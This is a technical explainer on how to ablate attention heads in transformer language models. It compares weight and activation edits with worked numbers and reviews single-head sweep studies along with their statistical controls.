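Setting head 1's query column to zero makes its query 0 at both tokens, so every attention score is also 0. The softmax turns these equal scores into equal shares, so head 1 averages its values 2 and 0 to get 1, and writes (1, 1). The layer's output is then (4, −2). Zeroing the key column has the same effect, because each score is the product of a query and a key.

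This edit removes only (0.5, 0.5) of the (1.5, 1.5) that head 1 wrote. In a language model with a causal mask, the head would average its values over the current token and all earlier ones, so at the hundredth token, each of the hundred tokens would receive 1% of the attention.

Uniform attention can also change the output more than removal does. If a head puts all its attention on the first token, where its value is 0, it writes nothing, so removing it has no effect. If its value at the second token is 10, uniform attention over these two tokens raises its weighted average from 0 to 5, and the head now adds a vector that the rest of the model never received from it before. Attention sinks with small values at the first token come close to this case.

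A query bias complicates this edit because, as *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) notes, its contribution to the score depends only on the keys. If head 1 had a query bias of 1, zeroing its query column would leave a query of 1 at every token. The scores at token 2 would be ln 3 and 0, the attention shares would be 3/4 and 1/4, and the head would write (1.5, 1.5), as it did before the edit. Zeroing the key column is safer in a model like GPT-2, where the softmax cancels the remaining key bias. Zeroing the key column also fails with rotary position encoding, because the rotation changes the remaining key bias at each position and the softmax no longer cancels it.

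Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, used this kind of edit on two Pythia models. They were looking for heads that help the model interpret an ambiguous word, for instance by attending from "lamb" to "marinated" in "marinated lamb". Their "zero-ablation" sets a head's W_Q and W_K to zero but leaves its values and output weights unchanged. This suits their question of whether the attention patterns are necessary, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing the whole head, so their scores are not comparable with those from zeroing a head's output.

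Pythia has query and key biases and uses rotary position encoding. If an edit zeroes a head's query and key weight matrices but keeps the biases, the score for attending from position $m$ to position $n$ is proportional to $b_Q^h R_{m-n} (b_K^h)^\top$. The head then has a fixed attention pattern that depends on the distance between tokens and not on which tokens they are, so the pattern need not be uniform.

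### Channels of the layer's output

A channel is one coordinate of the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Zeroing the first channel does not remove the first head, even though the example has two heads and two channels. It changes the layer's output from (4.5, −1.5) to (0, −1.5).

The edit removes both heads' contributions to the first channel, 1.5 from head 1 and 3 from head 2. The second channel still contains 1.5 from head 1 and −3 from head 2, so each head loses half of its output. Zeroing the first column of W_O instead of its first row has the same effect, apart from the output bias.

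Huang found this mistake in existing code and corrected it by editing the input to the output projection, where each head still has its own coordinates. The importance scores from the two versions were almost uncorrelated. Huang's code also runs tests before each experiment. One checks that the edit zeroes the chosen head's coordinates and no others, and another checks that undoing the edit restores the original output exactly.

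### When a weight edit equals an activation edit

Zeroing a head's output slice and zeroing its output before the projection always have the same effect. To prove it, write the layer's output as

$$Y = \sum_{g=1}^{H} Z^g W_O^g + b_O$$

where $Z^g$ is the weighted average of head $g$'s values, including any value bias. If a researcher sets $W_O^h$ to zero, the term for head $h$ becomes $Z^h \cdot 0 = 0$. If the researcher sets $Z^h$ to zero at every position, it becomes $0 \cdot W_O^h = 0$. The other terms are the same in both cases, because $Z^g$ depends only on $X$ and on head $g$'s own slices (or those it shares), and neither edit touches these. $Y$ is therefore identical. Every later layer receives the same input, so the model's predictions are identical too.

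The same argument works for several heads in different layers. The first edited layer produces the same output under both methods, so the next edited layer receives the same input, and so on up the network.

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, base their interventions on this sum. They looked for heads that help a model copy a domain name or an IP address from a record in the prompt, and removed each head by zeroing $Z^h$. They also split each head's term into one piece per coordinate of $Z^h$ and removed single coordinates, which they call neurons. Zeroing the whole slice gives the same result in any coordinates, since an invertible matrix times zero is zero. But the effect of removing a single coordinate can depend on the arbitrary matrix $N$ from the previous section, because $N$ changes how the head's term is split.

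Weight edits and activation edits stop being interchangeable when a researcher wants to edit only some positions. An activation edit can do this, but a weight edit applies to every position of every text until someone restores the weights. Kadir and colleagues removed heads at every position, but inserted a head's output from another prompt only at the last position, where the model gives its answer.

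In the example, the causal mask lets token 1 attend only to itself, so head 1's weighted average there is 2 and it writes (2, 2). If a researcher zeroes head 1 at token 2 alone, that (2, 2) stays in the residual stream at token 1, where a later-layer head at token 2 can still read it. Editing only the last position therefore measures the head's direct contribution there, while editing all positions also removes its indirect effects through earlier tokens.

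Activation edits can also vary with the text, which no fixed set of weights can imitate in general. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes a "pattern-preserving" ablation that runs the model twice. The first run records every head's attention weights. The second removes the chosen heads but makes the remaining heads reuse their recorded attention weights, so later heads attend to the same positions as before and only the content they copy can change. In that study, zeroing the heads gave similar results.

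A researcher can replace a head's output with a constant average by zeroing the head's output slice and adding its average output to the output bias. If the average differs between positions, the replacement requires an activation edit.

### Scaling a slice with a gate

A gate $\xi$ between 0 and 1 weakens a head without removing it. With $\xi = 0.5$, head 1 writes (0.75, 0.75) and the layer's output is (3.75, −2.25). Values above 1 amplify the head, and negative values flip the sign of what it writes. Kadir and colleagues use $1-\beta$ as the gate, so $\beta = 1$ removes the head completely.

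The layer's output changes in proportion to the gate, but the model's final answer usually does not, because the later layers are nonlinear. Half a head can cost much less or much more than half the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the gate is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h} = \sum_t (Z^h W_O^h)_t \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Y_t}$$

where the dot is the product of the vector that the head writes at token $t$ and the sensitivity of the loss to the layer's output there. Michel and colleagues use the average size of this slope as an estimate of importance. It takes one forward and one backward pass through the model per batch of text, instead of a separate test for each head, but it describes only small changes around $\xi = 1$.

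Gating the value slice has the same effect as gating the output slice if there is no value bias. With the bias of 0.5 from above, gating the value slice would make the head write $\xi$(1.5, 1.5) + (0.5, 0.5), because the gate does not scale the bias.

Scaling the query or key slice changes how sharply the head concentrates its attention. Multiplying head 1's query column by $c$ changes its scores at token 2 to $c \ln 3$ and 0, so its attention splits in the ratio $3^c$ to 1. For $c = 2$ the ratio is nine to one and the head writes (1.8, 1.8). For $c = 0.5$ it writes about (1.27, 1.27). For $c = 0$ the head attends equally to both tokens and still writes (1, 1), so zeroing the query slice doesn't remove its output.

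*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) ablates heads by multiplying their query, key, value and output blocks by a very small number $\epsilon$. Scaling the query and key blocks multiplies the attention scores by $\epsilon^2$, which makes the attention nearly uniform. Scaling the value and output blocks multiplies the vector the head writes by $\epsilon^2$, so with $\epsilon = 0.1$, head 1 would write about (0.01, 0.01). The study calls this method "Undifferentiated Attention", but scaling the value and output blocks is what removes the head. Scaling only the query and key blocks would make the attention just as uniform, but head 1 would still write about (1, 1).

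### Why masking every score does not remove a head

Attention layers hide a token by giving it a very large negative score, which the softmax turns into a share of almost zero. It seems to follow that giving every token such a score would switch the head off, but the softmax only compares scores with one another. If all $n$ scores in a row equal $-C$, each token's share is

$$\frac{e^{-C}}{n\,e^{-C}} = \frac{1}{n}$$

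for any finite $C$. The shares still add up to 1. In the example, head 1 would write (1, 1), exactly as if its query column were zero.

Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, study retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in a long text. They define ablation as replacing a head's whole matrix of scores with −10⁹ before the softmax. They state that the attention probabilities then approach zero and that the head can no longer gather information from any position. With an ordinary softmax, however, equal scores give uniform attention, so the head writes the average of its values over the text.

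Masking 25 "retrieval-transition heads" lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on multilingual arithmetic problems from 60.7% to 6.7%, while masking 25 random heads lowered it to 52.0%. If the experiment followed the formula, the model needs the retrieval-transition heads to attend selectively, or at least performs badly when they write an average of the whole text. The comparison between groups of heads is still informative because every group received the same edit, but it doesn't measure what happens when the heads write nothing.

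Patel and colleagues say they follow an earlier study of retrieval heads. According to the project description on ecosyste.ms' *Retrieval Head* page, that study's code masks either the head in the attention matrix or the head's query, depending on which attention routine is running. If masking the query means setting it to zero, the head again attends uniformly.

The result also depends on whether the code sets the scores to −10⁹ before or after it applies the causal mask. The reference code for PyTorch's `torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention` adds this mask to the scores, applies the softmax and then multiplies by the values. Setting the scores to −10⁹ before adding the mask makes the head average over the current and earlier tokens. Overwriting them afterwards erases the mask, so tokens in the prompt can attend to later ones. At token 1 of the example, head 1 would then write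 (1, 1) instead of (2, 2), because half its attention goes to a later token.

Adding −10⁹ to the existing scores, rather than replacing them, changes nothing in exact arithmetic, because the softmax cancels any shift that all scores share. In the usual 32-bit format it can still make the attention uniform, because numbers near −10⁹ are 64 apart and rounding removes most ordinary differences between scores.

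Replacing all scores with minus infinity makes every softmax numerator 0, and their sum as well, so dividing them gives "not a number", as an example in PyTorch's *Safe Softmax* shows. PyTorch's *Add a private _safe_softmax (#131060)* introduced a version for its attention function that turns these undefined shares into zeros. With this version, a head masked with minus infinity writes nothing, but masking with −10⁹ doesn't trigger the safeguard. In another attention routine, the code in PyTorch's *Update FlexAttention with masking semantic (#133373)* checks whether every score in the row is exactly minus infinity.

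In one family of models, setting all of a head's token scores to a large finite negative number, such as −10⁹, silences the head. The GPT-OSS models, which OpenAI released with open weights, give each head an extra learned score that competes with the tokens for attention but has no value attached. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes it as a "skip" option. If the extra score is left unchanged, it takes practically all the attention and the head writes nothing. *Heads of Security* (2026) states that shifting all the token scores equally moves attention to or from the extra score, unless the extra score is shifted too, in which case the shift cancels.

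In these models the attention on real tokens adds up to less than 1, and gokamoda (2026) derives that the value bias's contribution shrinks by the share that goes to the extra score. Suppose head 1 had an extra score of 0. At token 2, the exponentials would be 3 and 1 for the two tokens and 1 for the extra score, so the two tokens would get 4/5 of the attention. After zeroing the value column, a value bias of 0.5 would contribute (0.4, 0.4). This contribution would vary from token to token, so TransformerLens could no longer move it into the output bias as a constant.

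A researcher can avoid all these cases by multiplying the attention shares by zero after the softmax, or by zeroing $Z^h$ directly. Penzai's *KnockOutAttentionHeads* also acts after the softmax, but it redirects the head's attention to the first token instead of zeroing it, on the assumption that this is a reasonable default for many heads. In the example, head 1 would then write (2, 2), more than it wrote before the knock-out.

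### Shared key and value weights

In grouped-query attention, an edit to one key or value slice affects every head that uses it. If both heads in the example use head 1's key and value columns, each has attention shares of 3/4 and 1/4 at token 2 and a weighted average of 1.5. Head 1 writes (1.5, 1.5), head 2 writes (1.5, −1.5), and the layer's output is (3, 0).

Zeroing the shared value column removes both heads, so the output is (0, 0). Zeroing the shared key column makes both attention patterns uniform, so the heads write (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the output is (2, 0). Only zeroing head 1's output slice, the first row of W_O, removes that head alone and leaves head 2's output, (1.5, −1.5). Each head also has its own query slice, but zeroing it only makes that head's attention uniform.

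In Llama 3 8B, four query heads share each value slice, so zeroing one slice removes the output of all four. If a researcher records the resulting drop in performance as the importance of one head, that score includes the effect of the other three, and all four heads receive the same score. The viewpoint-rotation study's notation divides W_K and W_V into $H$ blocks, which works only when every head has its own keys and values. Kadir and colleagues avoid the problem by editing each query head's output, which stays separate even when heads share weights.

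### The edits compared

The first eleven rows of the table use the original example without biases or an extra attention score. The last two use the version with shared key and value weights, where the intact output is (3, 0). All outputs are for token 2.

| Edit | Head 1 writes | Layer's output | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.5, 1.5) | (4.5, −1.5) | Nothing | Everything |
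| Zero head 1's row of W_O | (0, 0) | (3, −3) | All of head 1, including its value bias | Head 2 and the output bias |
| Zero head 1's output before W_O, at every position | (0, 0) | (3, −3) | The same | The same |
| Zero head 1's column of W_V | (0, 0) | (3, −3) | Everything head 1 copies from the text | Any value bias |
| Zero head 1's column of W_Q | (1, 1) | (4, −2) | The influence of the reading token on the pattern | Values, output weights and any query bias |
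| Zero head 1's column of W_K | (1, 1) | (4, −2) | The influence of token content on the pattern | Values and output weights; with rotary encoding, also any key bias |
| Multiply head 1's row of W_O by 0.5 | (0.75, 0.75) | (3.75, −2.25) | Half of head 1's contribution | The other half, with the same attention pattern |
| Set all of head 1's scores to −10⁹ | (1, 1) | (4, −2) | All selectivity in the pattern | Values, output weights and biases |
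| Set all of head 1's scores to −∞, with PyTorch's safe softmax | (0, 0) | (3, −3) | All of head 1 | Head 2 and the output bias |
| Redirect head 1 to the first token | (2, 2) | (5, −1) | The learned pattern | The first token's value, at full strength |
| Zero the first channel of the layer's output | (0, 1.5) | (0, −1.5) | Part of both heads | The other part of both heads |
| Zero the shared column of W_V | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | What every head in the group copies | Any value bias |
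| Zero the shared column of W_K | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | The influence of token content on every pattern in the group | Values and output weights of the whole group |

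## Experiments that delete one head at a time

The most direct way to use these edits is to remove each head in turn. The researcher zeroes one head's output (or its slice of W_O), measures performance on a fixed set of examples, and restores the head before removing the next. For a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads, this takes $L \times H$ runs, plus one run of the intact model. The researcher then ranks the heads by importance score, which is the drop in performance when a head is removed.

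Deleting one head at a time takes one run per head, so larger models need more runs. GPT-2 small needs 144, and Huang completed a full set of experiments on it in about 200 seconds on an ordinary processor. Llama 3.1 8B needs 1,024 runs and Qwen 2.5 14B needs 1,920, and each run may involve a whole benchmark. To reduce the number of runs, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, remove random groups of heads and estimate each head's contribution by regression, which takes only 100 to 400 runs. They still use the full sweep as the standard for judging this faster method.

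### The first sweeps

Michel and colleagues ran such sweeps on two models in 2019. One translated English into French and had six layers of 16 heads in each of three places: the encoder, which processes the English sentence; the decoder, which generates the French one; and the connection between them. The other was BERT, an early language model with 144 heads, which they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

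The intact model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing a single head changed the score significantly (p < 0.01) for only 8 of the 96 encoder heads, and 4 of those removals raised it. Removing head 6 in layer 1 lowered the score the most, by 0.53 points. The other three significant drops were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.31 points, and the gains ranged from 0.15 to 0.24.

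With 96 tests at that threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result, so most of the eight effects are probably real. They are also small. Even the most important encoder head accounted for only 1.5% of the model's score. For most heads in BERT, removing that head alone also changed accuracy little.

Michel and colleagues concluded that most heads are redundant "given the rest of the model". The qualification matters because each run removes only one head and leaves in place any others that do the same job. Michel and colleagues therefore also pruned many heads together, using a gradient-based score to choose them.

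They also checked whether the ranking depended on the test set by repeating the translation sweep on a collection of noisy text and the BERT sweep on sentence pairs from other kinds of writing. In both models, the effects of removing each head correlated above 0.5 between the two datasets. The ranking therefore carries over to some extent to new texts, at least when the task stays the same.

### Removals that improve performance

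The four encoder heads whose removal raised BLEU might have been peculiar to one model. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for such heads in three models with about three billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Qwen and SmolLM families. They used four tests: arithmetic, programming, choosing the most likely ending of a passage, and yes/no questions.

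For each model and test, they removed each head in turn and kept the ten whose removal gave the best results. They then tried removing every combination of up to three of these, chose the best one, and measured it on examples not used in the search. Accuracy rose in all 12 cases. SmolLM3 improved most, from 70.4% to 83.5% on arithmetic, and Llama 3.2 3B went from 68.0% to 74.3% on the same test. Most of the other gains were between 1 and 3 percentage points. Some of those could be luck, since Qwen's gain on arithmetic, for example, amounts to 14 more correct answers out of 1,000.

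Nguyen and colleagues offer one possible explanation for why training would produce a head that makes the model worse. They prove it for a very simple attention model with three heads, trained on two tasks that share an input feature, where one task needs the feature and the other has to ignore it. Training concentrates the conflicting feature in particular heads. Removing such a head improves one task and damages the other, even though training has found the best solution for the two together. Nobody has shown that this happens in SmolLM3, but it is a good reason not to read a negative importance score as proof that a head is useless. The head may help on a task that the researcher didn't test.

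### Single heads with very large effects

In current language models, removing one head can do far more damage than Michel and colleagues saw. Llama 3.1 8B solves 78.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. When Bair and colleagues removed the head that their method ranked highest for this test, accuracy fell to 50.4%, while average accuracy on four general benchmarks didn't change. Their evidence for other skills is more mixed. Removing the top-ranked head for programming lowered the score by only 1.4 points. Removing the top-ranked head for swearing reduced the number of swear words the model produced by 82%, but they measured this on only 12 prompts, half of which they had also used to find the heads.

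A large drop on one task doesn't mean the head is specialised for that task, because removing the head may harm other tasks too. Bair and colleagues also found heads, mostly in the first two layers, whose removal damages performance on nearly every task. They call these universal heads. Without head 29 in layer 1 (counting from zero), Llama 3.1 8B lost 81 percentage points on mathematics, 63 on programming and 38 on the general benchmarks. On GSM8K it often repeated a single sentence, and on one set of programming problems it answered every question with the same function for recognising prime numbers.

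A researcher who ran only the mathematics test would have ranked this head first and might have called it a mathematics head. Bair and colleagues therefore filter out universal heads before they report task-specific ones. As a further check, they removed five random heads at a time, which lowered the GSM8K score by 6 points on average, with a standard deviation of nearly 6. Removing arbitrary heads could therefore easily cause a drop of a few points.

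### Huang's sweep of GPT-2 small

Huang's study is about what a single-head experiment needs to support a causal claim. In the main task, copying, each example has four common words, a full stop, and the first three words again, as in "table river green house. table river green". The correct next word is the fourth, "house". A second task is addition, with prompts such as "Q: 7+12=" and both numbers between 1 and 20. Each task has 200 examples.

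Huang first ran the whole sweep twice, once with the misplaced edit to the layer's output channels and once with the correct edit. Across the 144 heads, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.057, and the two top-five lists shared no heads. The scores differed by an average of 0.067 nats per head (a nat is one unit of natural log-probability), while correctly removing a head had an average effect of only about 0.03 nats. The faulty code still produced a ranking in which some heads clearly stood out, so a researcher could not have told from its output that they were the wrong heads.

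### Floor and ceiling effects

GPT-2 small got none of the 200 additions right, so removing a head can't lower its accuracy on this task. Because of this floor effect, every head would receive an importance score of zero or below, however much its removal disturbed the model.

The model was right 99.5% of the time on the copying task, so removing a head could noticeably change accuracy only by pushing the right word out of first place. The right word's average log-probability was −0.83, a probability of about 44%, so it could fall a long way while the word stayed in first place.

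Log-probability avoids both problems here. It averaged −7.44 on the additions, equivalent to a probability of about 0.06%, and it can rise or fall from that value as easily as from any other. Huang therefore used it to choose and test heads.

However, it can also reach a ceiling. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, scored heads in four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning usually ends by stating the answer, so the model only has to repeat it in the official answer. The loss on the answer tokens was between 0.00009 and 0.0036, which means probabilities above 99.6%, so there was almost nothing left for removing a head to change.

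These scores were misleading. In two of the four models, a single head received more than 96% of the total importance, and the rankings agreed only weakly with those from the reasoning tokens (rank correlations of 0.12 to 0.35). Mishra recommends scoring the reasoning tokens instead. Log-probability is the better measure only when the model is still uncertain about the scored tokens.

### Discovery and held-out examples

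A sweep produces many noisy scores, and picking the heads with the highest ones makes those heads look more important than they are. Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any effect and each score was off by an independent random error. The highest score would still be about 2.6 standard errors above zero on average, and a researcher who judged it as if it were the only score measured would call it highly significant.

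The remedy is to choose the heads on one set of examples and measure them on another. Before computing any effects, Huang split the 200 copying examples into a discovery half, used only to find the five heads with the largest drops, and a held-out half, used only to evaluate them. Errors that inflated a head's drop on the discovery half don't recur on the held-out half, so the held-out measurement is unbiased.

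The five heads were heads 0, 7 and 10 in layer 0, head 3 in layer 1, and head 0 in layer 11, with layers and heads counted from zero. On the held-out half, removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average (95% confidence interval 0.353 to 0.474). A drop of 0.412 nats multiplies the word's probability by about two thirds. The average is over five separate removals, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing all five heads at once.

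The selection made little difference. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974. This is probably because the examples are so uniform, and the selection would matter more on a varied benchmark. The held-out half protects against chance in the choice of examples, but because both halves come from the same generator, we can't tell from it whether the heads matter for other forms of copying.

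### Matched controls

To judge whether a drop of 0.412 nats was large, Huang compared it with two kinds of matched control. The first was 1,000 random sets of five heads drawn from the whole model. Their average effect was 0.029 nats, and 90% of the effects fell between −0.033 and 0.113 nats.

The second control accounts for depth. Four of the five selected heads are in the first two layers, where any disturbance passes through almost the whole network, so they might score highly for that reason alone. Huang therefore drew another 1,000 sets from the unselected heads, matching the number selected in each layer. Each set contained three of the nine remaining heads in layer 0, one from layer 1 and one from layer 11. The average effect rose to 0.051 nats, still only an eighth of the selected heads' 0.412 nats, and no set in either control came close to that figure.

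Huang converts such a comparison into a p-value by counting. If $k$ of $B$ control sets do at least as well as the selected heads, then

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

With $k = 0$ and $B = 1{,}000$, this gives 0.001, the lowest value the test can produce. With 20 control sets, the lowest value would be 0.048. These controls require no new measurements, because a sweep has already measured every head. The researcher only has to average different selections from the same list.

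*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) shows that drawing many sets of heads matters in models that read images as well as text. Kadir and Sonntag tested sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B with two interventions. One steered the heads' attention towards a chosen part of the image, and the other stopped them from attending to the image.

In the steering test, none of the selected sets of heads steered the model significantly better than random sets from the same layers. The selected sets scored between −0.30 and +0.17, and the random sets scored between −0.34 and +0.84. Two earlier studies of such heads each used only one random set for comparison. Depending on which set was drawn, that comparison could have made the same heads look very effective or useless.

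The blocking test produced a much clearer result. Random sets scored close to zero, while two of the selected sets scored 0.116 and 0.126, higher than all 250 of their controls. Kadir and Sonntag then tested whether general damage could explain these scores. They blocked whole layers, attention sinks, and random sets of up to 400 heads, and none of these scored above 0.025. Matched controls can therefore support a claim as well as undermine it. The 100 heads with the most attention on the image scored −0.002, so the model did not depend on them.

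### Task specificity

The controls show that Huang's five heads matter more for copying than other heads do, but not whether they matter for copying in particular. To test this, Huang removed the same heads on the additions and subtracted the average drop there from the drop on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, so removing them also caused a drop of about 0.27 nats on the additions, two thirds of the drop on copying.

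Some random sets of heads had a difference larger than 0.139, and the p-value was 0.078. Huang had decided in advance to repeat the experiment once with 500 examples per task. In that run, the selected heads again had a larger effect than both kinds of control, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. If the heads had a special role in copying, more data should have made the evidence stronger.

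Much of the effect may thus be general disruption. The position of the heads fits this reading, since Bair and colleagues found their universal heads in the first two layers as well. But the addition problems are not an ideal comparison, because GPT-2 small can't solve them, so the test measures changes in the probability of an answer the model would never give. A second task that the model performs well would be more informative.

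Huang repeated everything on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 with 72 heads.

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between misplaced and correct edits | 0.057 | 0.001 |
| Heads shared by the two top-five lists | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy on copying | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy on additions | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Held-out effect of the five selected heads | 0.412 nats | 0.586 nats |
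| Held-out effect of random sets | 0.029 nats | 0.080 nats |
| Held-out effect of sets from the same layers | 0.051 nats | 0.054 nats |
| Rank correlation between the two halves | 0.974 | 0.957 |
| Effect on copying minus effect on additions | 0.139 nats (p = 0.078); 0.056 nats (p = 0.274) with 500 examples | 0.492 nats (p = 0.001) |

Most of the findings carry over, but DistilGPT2 passes the specificity test that GPT-2 small fails. Removing its five heads raises the loss on the additions by only about 0.09 nats. The same procedure can lead to different conclusions about two closely related models, so a researcher has to run the specificity test on each. Huang notes that the experiments covered only one model family, used only one split into halves, and did not repeat the removals with average outputs in place of zeros.

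### Necessity and a head's role

A head that passes all of these tests, including the one for specificity, is necessary, on average, for a certain task. Researchers often also want to describe what the head contributes, for instance by saying that it carries the instruction to add rather than subtract. They usually support such a description by also showing that they can read the operation out of the head's activations and that restoring those activations repairs the damage.

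Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether individual heads hold an instruction such as "add". If a head does, inserting its activation from an addition problem into a subtraction problem should make the model add. Quirke used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with 25 questions of each of five kinds: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates, and clock times. The study ran four tests on heads.

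1. Necessity. Quirke removed each head in turn and measured the drop in the right answer's log-probability, minus the largest drop on any other kind of question. The five heads with the best scores formed a set. Including a control category of factual questions, there were 18 combinations of model and question type, and 13 yielded a set that was clearly selective.
2. Decodability. A simple classifier tried to tell from the selected heads' activations which kind of question the model was reading. It was right 76% to 93% of the time.
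3. Reversal. Quirke removed a head everywhere and then restored its original activations, either only at the tokens of the question or only at the tokens of the answer.
4. Transfer. Quirke inserted the head's activations from one question into another that was similar in form but required a different operation.

Restoring a head at every token undoes its removal, so full repair would be guaranteed. The reversal test therefore only adds information about timing, by separating heads that the model needs while reading the question from those it needs while answering.

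The first head in the Qwen set for clock times did well on the first three tests. Removing all five heads in the set worsened performance by 1.875 nats on clock-time questions and by at most 0.486 nats on any other kind. Restoring the first head repaired 82% of the damage from its removal when done at the question's tokens and 6% when done at the answer's tokens.

Quirke then moved the head's activations from a question that required adding hours to one that required subtracting them. The log-probability of the answer that addition would give rose by 1.209 nats. In a control where both questions required the same operation and differed only in their details, the log-probability of the first question's answer rose by 1.338 nats. The head had carried over something about the first question in general, with no visible contribution from the operation, so the first result does not show that the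 head stores "addition".

The other heads that the models needed while reading the question gave similar results. In the table, layers and heads count from zero.

| Model and questions | Head | Damage repaired at the question's tokens | Effect of transfer on the other operation's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | Layer 0, head 0 | 82% | +1.209 nats, but +1.338 in the control |
| Llama, digits | Layer 0, head 5 | 100% | +0.001 nats |
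| Llama, comparisons | Layer 8, head 11 | 95% | −0.21 nats |
| Llama, comparisons | Layer 6, head 4 | 104% | −0.02 nats |
| Mistral, dates | Layer 25, head 12 | 102% | +0.001 nats |
| Mistral, comparisons | Layer 8, head 1 | 95% | A change, but a comparable one in the control |

Two complete sets of five heads in Mistral also failed. In total, Quirke ran the transfer test with all its controls on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and operation, and no head or set passed cleanly.

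Head 12 in layer 23 of Qwen, which dominated the set for arithmetic, failed in a different way. Restoring it at the question's tokens repaired only 2% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired all of it, so the head appears to support the answer after other components have worked it out. Its selectivity also depended on the measure. By log-probability, removing it hurt arithmetic more than anything else. But when Quirke counted wrong answers instead, removing it lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points on arithmetic and by up to 10 on the other questions, mostly those about clock times. A researcher who claims that a model loses an ability should therefore check its answers as well as its log-probabilities.

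Transfer could fail even if a head holds the instruction "add", because other components have also processed the question, and the head might be unable to override them when the question plainly specifies subtraction. Quirke tested whether the method could detect a portable instruction at all. In Qwen, inserting a known task vector (an average activation that represents a task) into a prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate from 27% to 80%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified a different task. In a small transformer trained for the purpose, an inserted vector overrode the explicit instruction in only one of three training runs.

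Quirke therefore doesn't conclude that these heads lack such an instruction. But the study shows that a head can pass the first three tests without passing the fourth, so the usual evidence doesn't establish that a head carries a reusable operation. The sample is small, at 25 questions of each kind, and most of the transfer results have no confidence intervals.

### Behaviour outside the test

A head that passed the transfer test might still do other things on other texts. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for inspecting what a head does across a broad sample of text, and apply it to heads in Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5. They conclude from these cases and earlier work that a head's behaviour on the full range of data rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

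One of the heads was already known from research on how the model breaks lines. It attends from one line break to the previous one and helps to measure the length of the line. Luger and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, the same head also connects the parts of long words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two parts of years, such as "1" and "776". It attends strongly for the years 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones.

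Removing this head removes all three behaviours, even if the researcher is studying only one. On a test of line breaking, its importance score would reflect only the line breaks. On a history text without line breaks, the score would reflect the words and years, and a researcher might give the head a completely different name. Both scores would be correct, but each would measure only part of the head's importance.

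A second head was known for picking the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. It seems to have the more general role of finding content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to mention again. The multiple-choice task revealed a real behaviour but made it look much more specialised than it is.

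A narrow test could also miss some heads. Huang's task requires exact repetition, but Luger and colleagues describe a copying head that matches sounds. In a poem, it attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", which helps the model end the line. This head could score low on exact repetition even if the model needs it for rhyme.

Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to observe these heads and didn't remove them, so their study doesn't measure how much the model depends on any of the behaviours. They also chose a handful of heads that looked interesting, so "rarely" is a judgement from experience rather than a measured rate. Michel and colleagues found a correlation above 0.5 between datasets, which is useful evidence on the other side, but they kept the task the same in both comparisons.

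### What a careful single-head result supports

In Huang's experiments on GPT-2 small, zeroing one of these five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word on four-word copying sequences by 0.41 nats on average, about eight times as much as zeroing other heads in the same layers. This claim depends on the texts, the edit, the measure and the comparison, and would be false or unsupported if any of them were missing or badly chosen. The results don't justify calling the heads "copying heads", because the specificity test failed. In DistilGPT2, the effect was larger on copying than on addition.

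A sweep can't support stronger claims. A claim about when the model needs a head requires a restoration experiment like Quirke's, and a claim that the head carries an operation requires a transfer with controls. To give the head a name meant to apply generally, researchers need to survey its behaviour on ordinary text, then test the effect of removing it on the other tasks the survey identifies.

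A score near zero supports a weaker conclusion than a large one. It means that the model can do without the head on these examples when everything else is intact. The head may still do relevant work that other heads or later layers can do in its place.

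## Experiments that remove many heads together

Researchers remove several heads at once to test whether other heads can compensate for the loss of a low-scoring head. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) did this in a 51-million-parameter model with 8 layers of 16 heads. The training text mixed short stories with a retrieval task, in which a passage contains a secret code (one of 512 words) that the model must predict later in the passage.

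Four heads in the first layer attend strongly to where the code first appears. Xu found them by tracking how varied each head's output became during training, so the choice of heads didn't depend on ablation results. Xu then zeroed their outputs, separately and together, and measured accuracy on the retrieval task.

| Heads removed from the first layer | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | – |
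| Head 3 | 0.831 | 0.012 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 | 0.036 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 | 0.071 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 | 0.247 |
| All four | 0.151 | 0.692 |
| Four other heads | 0.847 | −0.004 |
| All 16 heads | 0.129 | 0.714 |

The four single drops add up to 0.366, little more than half of the 0.692 that the model loses when all four heads go.

### Interaction between heads

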